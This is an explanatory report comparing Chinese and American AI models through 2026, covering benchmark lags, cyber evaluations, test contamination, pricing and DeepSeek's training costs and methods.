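Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. In Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), analysts said that K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which gave the gap as a percentage and used June's results, so it did not include K3.

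Test results supported the excitement about K3. According to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3*, the testing company Vals AI ranked it second in the world, behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Investors seem to have worried most about K3's Chinese rivals, since shares in Z.ai fell 21.9% and shares in MiniMax fell 13.8%.

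scaling01 then worked out the lag on two indexes and got very different answers. Artificial Analysis combines its benchmarks into an Intelligence Index with weights that its staff choose. On that index K3 came between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The lag was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months, and interpolation gave 1.5. The trend lines through the two countries' models were 2.9 months apart. On ECI, however, K3 came between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, both of which were more than four months old. That is where the 4.4 to 5.3 months come from.

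K3 was strongest on agentic tasks and short programming problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Unlike ECI, the index doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics, which counts for more on ECI. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers ECI for general capability.

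This is a reasonable choice, but the shorter lag still matters. ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that programs well on its own could help build its successor. Anyone worried about that might care more about K3's coding than its mathematics. But public coding tests may overstate how well Chinese models program. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 did not hold up on CAISI's private programming test, where the model scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

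The ECI figure was also provisional. Epoch had tested K3 on only some benchmarks, so scaling01 combined Epoch's results with some that Moonshot had published and calculated a score of 155.5. Earlier, scaling01 had estimated 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score. The difference equals about two months of progress at the recent rate.

If both trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI. The ECI trend lines are the basis for the estimates that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April launch.

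### What the two governments found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the launch. The two institutes tested only hacking and found K3 well below the best American models but better than GLM-5.2.

In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models turned an average of 20 of the 41 flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. K3 did this with none of them. The other test was the simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps,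 compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and their results would not support a precise estimate. K3's overall hacking score had a wider error margin than other models' scores because it depended on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary customers would notice a smaller difference because their version blocks some requests. Still, the results show that K3 had not caught up in hacking, one of the abilities governments were most concerned about.

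In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He added that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". His estimate is a judgement based on many tests and users' reports, and is close to what scaling01 calculated from ECI.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks cited K3 as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. On another occasion, according to 80,000 Hours, he put the American lead at "six to nine months". The best ECI estimate for K3 was only slightly below that range, so the model was weak evidence that the lead had changed.

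### The gap at the end of 2026

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed every other open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But by then Anthropic had a stronger model than OpenAI's on that index, and it soon released another.

When Tom's Hardware published its article, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) puts the gap at only 11 to 12 points. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* has similar figures, 58 for the leading Claude model and 46 for Kimi. Both probably exclude Fable 5.2. If so, the release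 of that one model added about six of the 18 points, while Kimi's score hardly changed.

These gaps aren't directly comparable with the one from July, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the autumn. Chinese models did slightly worse on the new tests, which include a measure of how often a model makes things up, so part of the apparent widening comes from the change in tests. Converting the 18-point gap into months would also require knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new tests. EconoTimes does give a lag on another scale, the Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, or about three months. But that American model may not have been the strongest at the time.

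The most useful recent estimate is Epoch's, which Tom's Hardware reports as a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate predates Fable 5.2, and Tom's Hardware does not explain how Epoch measured the gap. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, but the two figures may come from the same data, in which case their agreement adds little. ChinaTalk also puts China six to seven months behind, and adding its personal estimate of two months for unreleased models would make that eight to nine.

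Tom's Hardware warns that the lag could grow to nine months. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after the American government tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also cites The Information on DeepSeek's difficulties now that American labs protect their models better against distillation. Both would be good reasons to expect Chinese labs to slow down, but the article does not explain how the nine-month forecast was made. Its starting point of three to six months is Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, while Epoch's six to seven months compares one Chinese model with one American one, so the difference between these figures is not evidence that the lag is growing.

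The best-supported estimate of the gap between released Chinese and American models in December 2026 is six or seven months. The true gap could plausibly be four to nine months, because earlier results have changed a lot with the choice of model and tests.

### Is the gap closing?

An executive told NDTV in July 2026 that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon disappear. In September, ABC News wrote in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China "closes the technology gap". Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up although evaluations have consistently shown it behind. Both sides could be right, since a country can be behind and still be gaining. Testing whether the gap is closing requires comparing the two countries on the same tests over time.

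Epoch's series is the longest. Its drop from 14 months in May 2024 to single figures afterwards is larger than any plausible measurement error. But the drop happened only once, after a period in which the American frontier had hardly moved, so it is weak evidence of how fast China has caught up since. The later lags at release were 2.7, 5.6, 3.5, 7 and 8 months in 2025, and about five months for Kimi K3 in July 2026. China appears to be falling behind if the comparison starts with R1, but catching up if it starts with Kimi K2 Thinking. Individual estimates can easily be wrong by two months, and China's lag can grow by five months between major Chinese releases, so these few points would not reveal a steady change of a month or two a year.

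The best evidence that the gap narrowed comes from UK AISI, which compared models on similar hacking tasks in both periods. But its estimates of six to ten months and then four to seven months overlap, and the later one depends on two models released within about two months of each other. The fall in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six is weaker evidence, because the set of tests changed. The evidence for the widening that commentators described at the end of the year has the same problem and depends heavily on one Anthropic release.

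So the lag has not clearly grown or shrunk by more than the noise since the start of 2025. The evidence does rule out the claim that Chinese models have caught up, at least in general capability. No Chinese model has ever led ECI, and the shortest lag on it, R1's 2.7 months, had doubled by the time DeepSeek updated the model four months later.

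## What do public test scores leave out?

Some of the most widely quoted figures for the US–China gap in 2026 were percentages. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews. By October it was around 3%, a record low, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Most tests of general capability that year put China about six to eight months behind, which can be consistent with a gap of a few percent.

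### How 3% can be seven months

Stanford took its percentage from Arena, the site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, a 39-point lead means voters would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

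The percentage means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the votes would be the same and the lead would still be 39 points, but the percentage gap would be 8.4%.

In Stanford's figures, the top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 by 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap is a lag of roughly five months. On ECI, a seven-month lag is about nine points, less than 6% of a score of 160.

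Arena is a good measure of which answers people like, but voters can reward only the differences they notice. If two models both write a decent email, their votes are little help in judging which model could find a flaw in a web browser. Companies can also game Arena ratings. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that companies can test several variants of a model on the site and that training on Arena-style data improves results there.

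Bloomberg's percentage has a different problem. It probably comes at least partly from LiveBench, a ranking that ChinaTechNews mentions and that scores models out of 100. On any test with a maximum score, the gap between two models' scores shrinks as they near the maximum, even if the difference in their ability stays the same. On the invented benchmark used earlier to explain ECI, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, models with ECIs of 145 and 155 score 73% and 95%, a gap of 22 percentage points. Once both have improved by ten ECI points, they score 95% and 99%, a gap of four percentage points.

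On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, China caught up somewhat in 2026, but by much less than the percentages suggest. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's list of verified scores, the best American model had 92.5% in July and China's Kimi K3 had 60.4%. By late November the best scores were 95.8% for the United States and 78.1% for China, so the gap had almost halved, from 32 points to 18. But the American model's odds of solving a puzzle, meaning its ratio of successes to failures, were about eight times the Chinese model's in July and still more than six times as high in November.

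The choice of test can change the size of the gap even more. ARC Prize has tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on all three of its benchmarks:

| Test | GPT-6.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 94.5% | 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 78.1% | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 5.8% | 94 |

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can learn to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, DeepSeek trails the American leader by 94 points. A gap that large can be a lag of only a little over three months if the leader has just made a very large jump. An American model had scored only 7.8% on 9 July, 100 days before DeepSeek's result, and American scores then reached 30% later in July and almost 100% in early September. Some of that jump may come from the harness, the program that connects a model to the task, because ARC Prize's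 *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from more than one.

Lags in months are easier to compare than percentages, but they also leave things out, and the omissions don't all favour the same country.

### Models that companies have not released

One ChinaTalk writer adds two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview is one case to check that figure against. Anthropic was using the model internally in February 2026, five to nine weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Counting from February would lengthen the forecast wait for an equally capable Chinese model from 11 months to 12 or 13.

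The two-month adjustment is therefore plausible, though Mythos alone would justify a slightly smaller one. The version a company first uses internally may also be weaker than the one it later announces.

The adjustment to the lead in releases should be the difference between how long American and Chinese labs hold back finished models. If American labs hold theirs back for ten weeks and Chinese labs for two, the lead in capability is eight weeks longer than the lead in releases. Chinese labs may be taking longer to release models. If Z.ai had already finished some of the models it reportedly delayed for lack of chips, the adjustment for those models should be smaller.

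Labs in the US may also delay releases for longer. If other American labs followed Anthropic in holding back general releases, the measured lag could shrink to zero while Chinese models remained just as far behind the best American ones. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because companies rarely publish the date a model was ready.

### Practising for the test

A lab can raise its score on a public benchmark without making its model much better. It can train on the questions themselves, which researchers call contamination, or on thousands of similar ones. This happens outside China too. In 2025, critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test data and using special variants to climb the rankings. Meta disputed the accusations.

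Held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen, are the usual check. ARC Prize publishes some puzzles so that developers can learn the format, but it reports top scores only on unpublished sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The "semi-private" set used for most scores is not perfectly secret, because a few outside companies may have seen the puzzles while running the tests.

Kimi K3's ARC Prize scores show no sign that it memorised the public answers. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 solved a little over half of the 120 public puzzles and scored 60.4% on the hidden, semi-private set. If Moonshot had tuned the model to the public puzzles, K3 should have done much better on those. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because the public results record only a pass or fail on each puzzle.

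Software is the other area with a good held-out test, CAISI's PortBench. Comparing it with SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, gives a rough test of tuning. The scores come from CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2:

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |
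| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% |
| Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% |

The Chinese models look much weaker on the private test, PortBench, but so does GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with almost the same scores on both tests. Unless OpenAI tuned its model to the public test, SWE-bench, as heavily as the Chinese developers would have had to, the simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weak ones better. Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by eight points on SWE-bench but by only one on PortBench. Tuning to SWE-bench could explain that difference, but so could chance, since the margins of error on PortBench are about four points.

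CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 mini by three to seven points on each of three public mathematics contests. This might be the result of training on similar problems, but V4 Pro may simply be good at contest mathematics.

Tuning to public tests probably makes Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, but nobody has measured the effect separately. It could explain at most the six-month difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro, and the PortBench comparison suggests that this difference is due more to the choice of tests than to leaked questions.

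Chinese models don't always do worse on private tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 second on AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office assignments, and first on a test of automating work across business software.

### Different lags for different skills

An overall lag is an average over skills, so it depends on the mix of skills tested. The table below compares the best American result with GLM-5.2's on tests from CAISI's July evaluation, and adds Kimi K3's score on ARC-AGI-2. The last column divides the American model's odds of success by the Chinese model's. This ratio helps compare easy tests with hard ones, but it is unreliable when both scores are close to 100%.

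| Skill and test | Chinese model | Best American model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 99% | 1.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% | 2.0 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 75% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Attacking a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42% | 80% | 5.6 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3) | 60% | 93% | 8.1 |

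In coding and mathematics, the gap between Chinese and American AI widens as the work gets harder and less familiar. The common claim that China is closest in coding is true of everyday coding, such as building web pages, where voters on Arena preferred Kimi K3 to every American model. It is less true of large programming jobs that no model has seen before. In mathematics, the countries are level on school contests because nearly every recent model gets nearly everything right, but K3 was far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The gap is largest on abstract puzzles, which are designed to be unfamiliar.

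UK AISI has done the most careful work on one skill, hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains its estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that a technically minded beginner could do to eight that need more than ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

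GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro lagged by five months. The seven-month end of the range comes from the simulated networks, where V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. UK AISI gives these longer exercises less weight because it has only a few of them.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them, though it does not say by how much. A larger limitation is that the American models it matched to GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. Open models took four to seven months to reach the level of last winter's best models, but UK AISI warns that this does not predict how soon an open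 model will repeat the April jumps.

### Price, size and the number of copies

Leaderboards usually rank models by their best score, regardless of cost. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 this summer, at 60.4% and 61.4%. But K3 cost $1.59 per puzzle, while V4 Flash cost $0.04, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, about a tenth of K3's total, and uses only 13 billion of them at a time. Artificial Analysis (2026) still scored it at 50 on its index, against K3's 57. According to Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), the model is a 167-gigabyte download, and DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.27 for a million of output.

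American models of similar ability have often been far more expensive. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The price ratio was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

Chinese models have less of a price advantage over cheap American models. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By the following May, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, though its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In a Bloomberg Businessweek experiment that El Financiero published in Spanish, seven models each built the same coffee shop website. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Kimi K3 cost $11.91, but OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35, almost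 the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max at $4.08. Most of the seven sites worked perfectly.

Price is also a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Businessweek that Chinese companies accept thinner margins to win customers and that none of them has a clear path to profit. Some of the price difference therefore comes from investor subsidies rather than engineering.

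The number of copies a lab can run matters most for automated research, where a company with thousands of AI workers could try more ideas than one with hundreds. That number depends on the lab's computing power and how much each copy needs. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. If an American lab had the same advantage over a Chinese rival, but the American model needed three times as much computing power for the same work, the American lab could still run more than three times as many copies. Even if the two models had equal test scores, the American lab would have much more research capacity, so the scores would understate the American lead.

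Anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers, so a shortage of chips in China does not limit how many copies users elsewhere can run.

### Do the tests favour the United States?

American organisations run most of the tests discussed here, which gives Chinese companies some grounds for complaint. None of CAISI's nine benchmarks covers work in Chinese. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in such work.

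A fixed token budget may be a more serious bias. Testers usually give every model about the same number of tokens or attempts, even though a cheap model can try many more times for the same money. At the prices UK AISI calculated, one attempt by Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 45 attempts by V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 10% chance of solving a hard task on each independent attempt, 45 attempts would give it a 99% chance of solving it at least once. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and somebody has to recognise the successful attempt. Extra attempts also don't help when the chance of success is close to zero, as it may have been for the most serious browser attacks, which Kimi K3 never managed in UK AISI and CAISI's tests. For routine work that is easy to check, though, a test with equal spending on each model would make Chinese models look considerably better.

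The people who say that China has almost caught up have interests too. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the American lead had apparently shrunk "from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months in China Daily, a state newspaper, without explaining how he measured it. In the same article, Yu said that Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools. American testers found the largest gaps in much the same areas, so their choice of tests probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

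Adoption is the best evidence on China's side. Chinese models handled more than 60% of July traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. They also account for 41.4% of downloads of generative models on the hosting site Hugging Face, five percentage points more than American models. Qian objects that people mistake such successes for evidence of frontier capability, and the experience of one customer in the Businessweek article supports her. Ben Cera, who runs the San Francisco start-up Polsia, cut his AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of the work to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. He kept Anthropic's model for tasks that customers wait for, and said he would use it for everything if cost were not a problem.

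## What did DeepSeek and later open-weight releases show?

In January 2025 many people heard for the first time that Chinese AI was almost as good as American AI and far cheaper. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released a general-purpose model called V3 in December. On 20 January it released R1, which is V3 with extra training in reasoning, and the story spread that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 for $6 million. Some investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and shares in Nvidia, which designs most of them, fell by about 17%. According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market*, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value and the whole stock market lost about $1 trillion.

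DeepSeek published the weights of both models, along with papers describing the training in detail, so outsiders can check many of the claims.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps to process every token. V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, so it needs only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Most of its layers contain 257 small networks, the "experts". One of them processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs.

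This works only if the tokens spread across all the experts. If a few experts get most of the work, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this imbalance with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers an expert's score when the expert has too much work and slightly raises it when the expert has too little, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

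The experts also sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each other a lot of data. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, one of several stages of that traffic could have taken 11 days over the network between machines. DeepSeek reduced the delay by doing arithmetic while the data travelled and by making neighbouring experts more likely to work on the same tokens. Even so, the chips did only about 23% of the arithmetic they were capable of during the 55-day run.

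DeepSeek's other main saving comes from latent attention, which reduces memory use. When a model writes, it refers back to all the earlier text. To avoid recalculating everything, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. V3 instead stores one shorter, compressed list and expands it when the key and value are needed again. This takes some extra arithmetic, but the main benefit is that the model is cheaper to run. That probably made R1 cheaper to train too, because the model had to write millions of long answers during training.

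Neither idea was new in December 2024, since DeepSeek had used both in V2 earlier that year. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and the language model Mixtral used one in January 2024.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The company describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

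1. Choose 32 problems in mathematics, coding or logic whose answers a program can check, and have the model write 16 answers to each.
2. Give each answer a reward for being correct and for following the required layout.
3. For each problem, subtract the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward, then divide by the standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, without letting it move too far from its previous version.
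5. Start again with new problems. DeepSeek did this 10,400 times.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that four of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a strong model to start from, and Epoch AI considers developing V3 to have been most of the work.

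R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, without any worked solutions from people. Its answers became longer, and it started to check and correct them, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3, training it first on a few thousand readable examples. It then repeated the trial-and-error training, trained the model on about 800,000 example answers, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

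R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, but o1 led on graduate-level science questions by 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from China. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek gave scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. On ECI, R1 was between one and four months behind the American frontier, depending on the method.

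### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its famous $5.576 million cost for V3 by multiplying the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used the same method for R1's extra training in a later version of the R1 paper. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips than the standard H100.

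| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI found that 2,048 H800s could do this in the time DeepSeek reported, and it saw no evidence that the company had understated its costs.

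But the total covers only final runs. DeepSeek wrote that the V3 figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation removes one component to see how much it contributed). The figure also leaves out staff and the cost of buying the chips. The table also omits DeepSeek's earlier tests of the R1 method on a smaller model using older chips.

Estimates of the company's total spending are hundreds of times higher. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The firm believes DeepSeek has access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* puts the total at around 50,000 Nvidia chips, including other types. These are outside estimates, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*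 gives the server cost as $1.3 billion. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading. Still, at DeepSeek's own price of $2 per chip-hour, using just the 20,000 H800s and H100s for a year would cost about $350 million, or 60 times the cost of the final runs.

Confusion about the number continued after DeepSeek published the cost of R1's extra training. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that training R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 chips. That figure covers the last three stages in the table, all of which required V3.

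A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was therefore several times cheaper than a comparable American model, not hundreds of times. He guessed that DeepSeek had within a factor of two or three as many chips as the major American labs, if the reports that it had 50,000 were true.

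### Did R1 show that chips no longer matter?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while o1 may have taken about 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. This gap seems at first to support the investors who sold Nvidia shares.

The figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on top of GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. The figure for R1 is firmer, though it appears to include about 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP for reasoning training, which Epoch estimated before DeepSeek published the details. Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but the real number was 512. Without that estimate, R1 would be at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which hardly changes the comparison.

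Even if the ratio of ten is right, it shows only that a lab could follow o1 with a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek already knew that a reasoning model was possible, and it had many more chips for experiments than it used in the final runs. Cheaper training also doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips. Amodei argues that when a new method halves the cost of a given level of ability, companies usually spend the same money on a better model. Soon after R1's release, SemiAnalysis, as quoted by OODA Loop, observed that the DeepSeek models had already increased demand for Nvidia's chips and affected their prices.

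The models that followed are a better test. Epoch AI has estimated both the compute and the ECI score of several of them:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
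| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained about four points between May and December 2025 with only 5% more compute, so better methods can replace some chips. But the best American score rose by about six points over the same months, from o3's to Gemini 3 Pro's, so DeepSeek still fell further behind. The comparison is rough because each score is uncertain by several points.

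xAI used perhaps 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as DeepSeek did for V3.2, but Grok 4 scored only one point higher. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. A lot of compute evidently doesn't guarantee a strong model, but the labs that led the index generally had a lot of it.

Epoch concludes that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it acknowledges that the evidence is limited. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Both Chinese companies also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could copy published methods.

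DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, had a much quieter reception in April 2026 than R1 had fifteen months earlier. The reception is weak evidence about the importance of chips, because investors may simply have got used to cheap Chinese models. CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier is better evidence, because it shows that DeepSeek, which had supposedly made chips unimportant, still had not caught up.

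### Was V3 just the next step in a long fall in costs?

Amodei thought V3 was roughly what people should have expected, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company got there first. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in training cost, so a model of its quality should have cost about eight times less than they did.

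On these assumptions, V3's $5.6 million was on trend if the American models had cost about $45 million. If they cost $30 million, a model like V3 should have cost under $4 million, and DeepSeek paid more than expected. But the fourfold yearly fall in cost is a guess. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model like V3 should have cost about $9 million, which would mean that DeepSeek spent less than the trend predicted. Amodei used the higher number because he thought progress had sped up and the older estimate left out improvements in hardware and efficiency.

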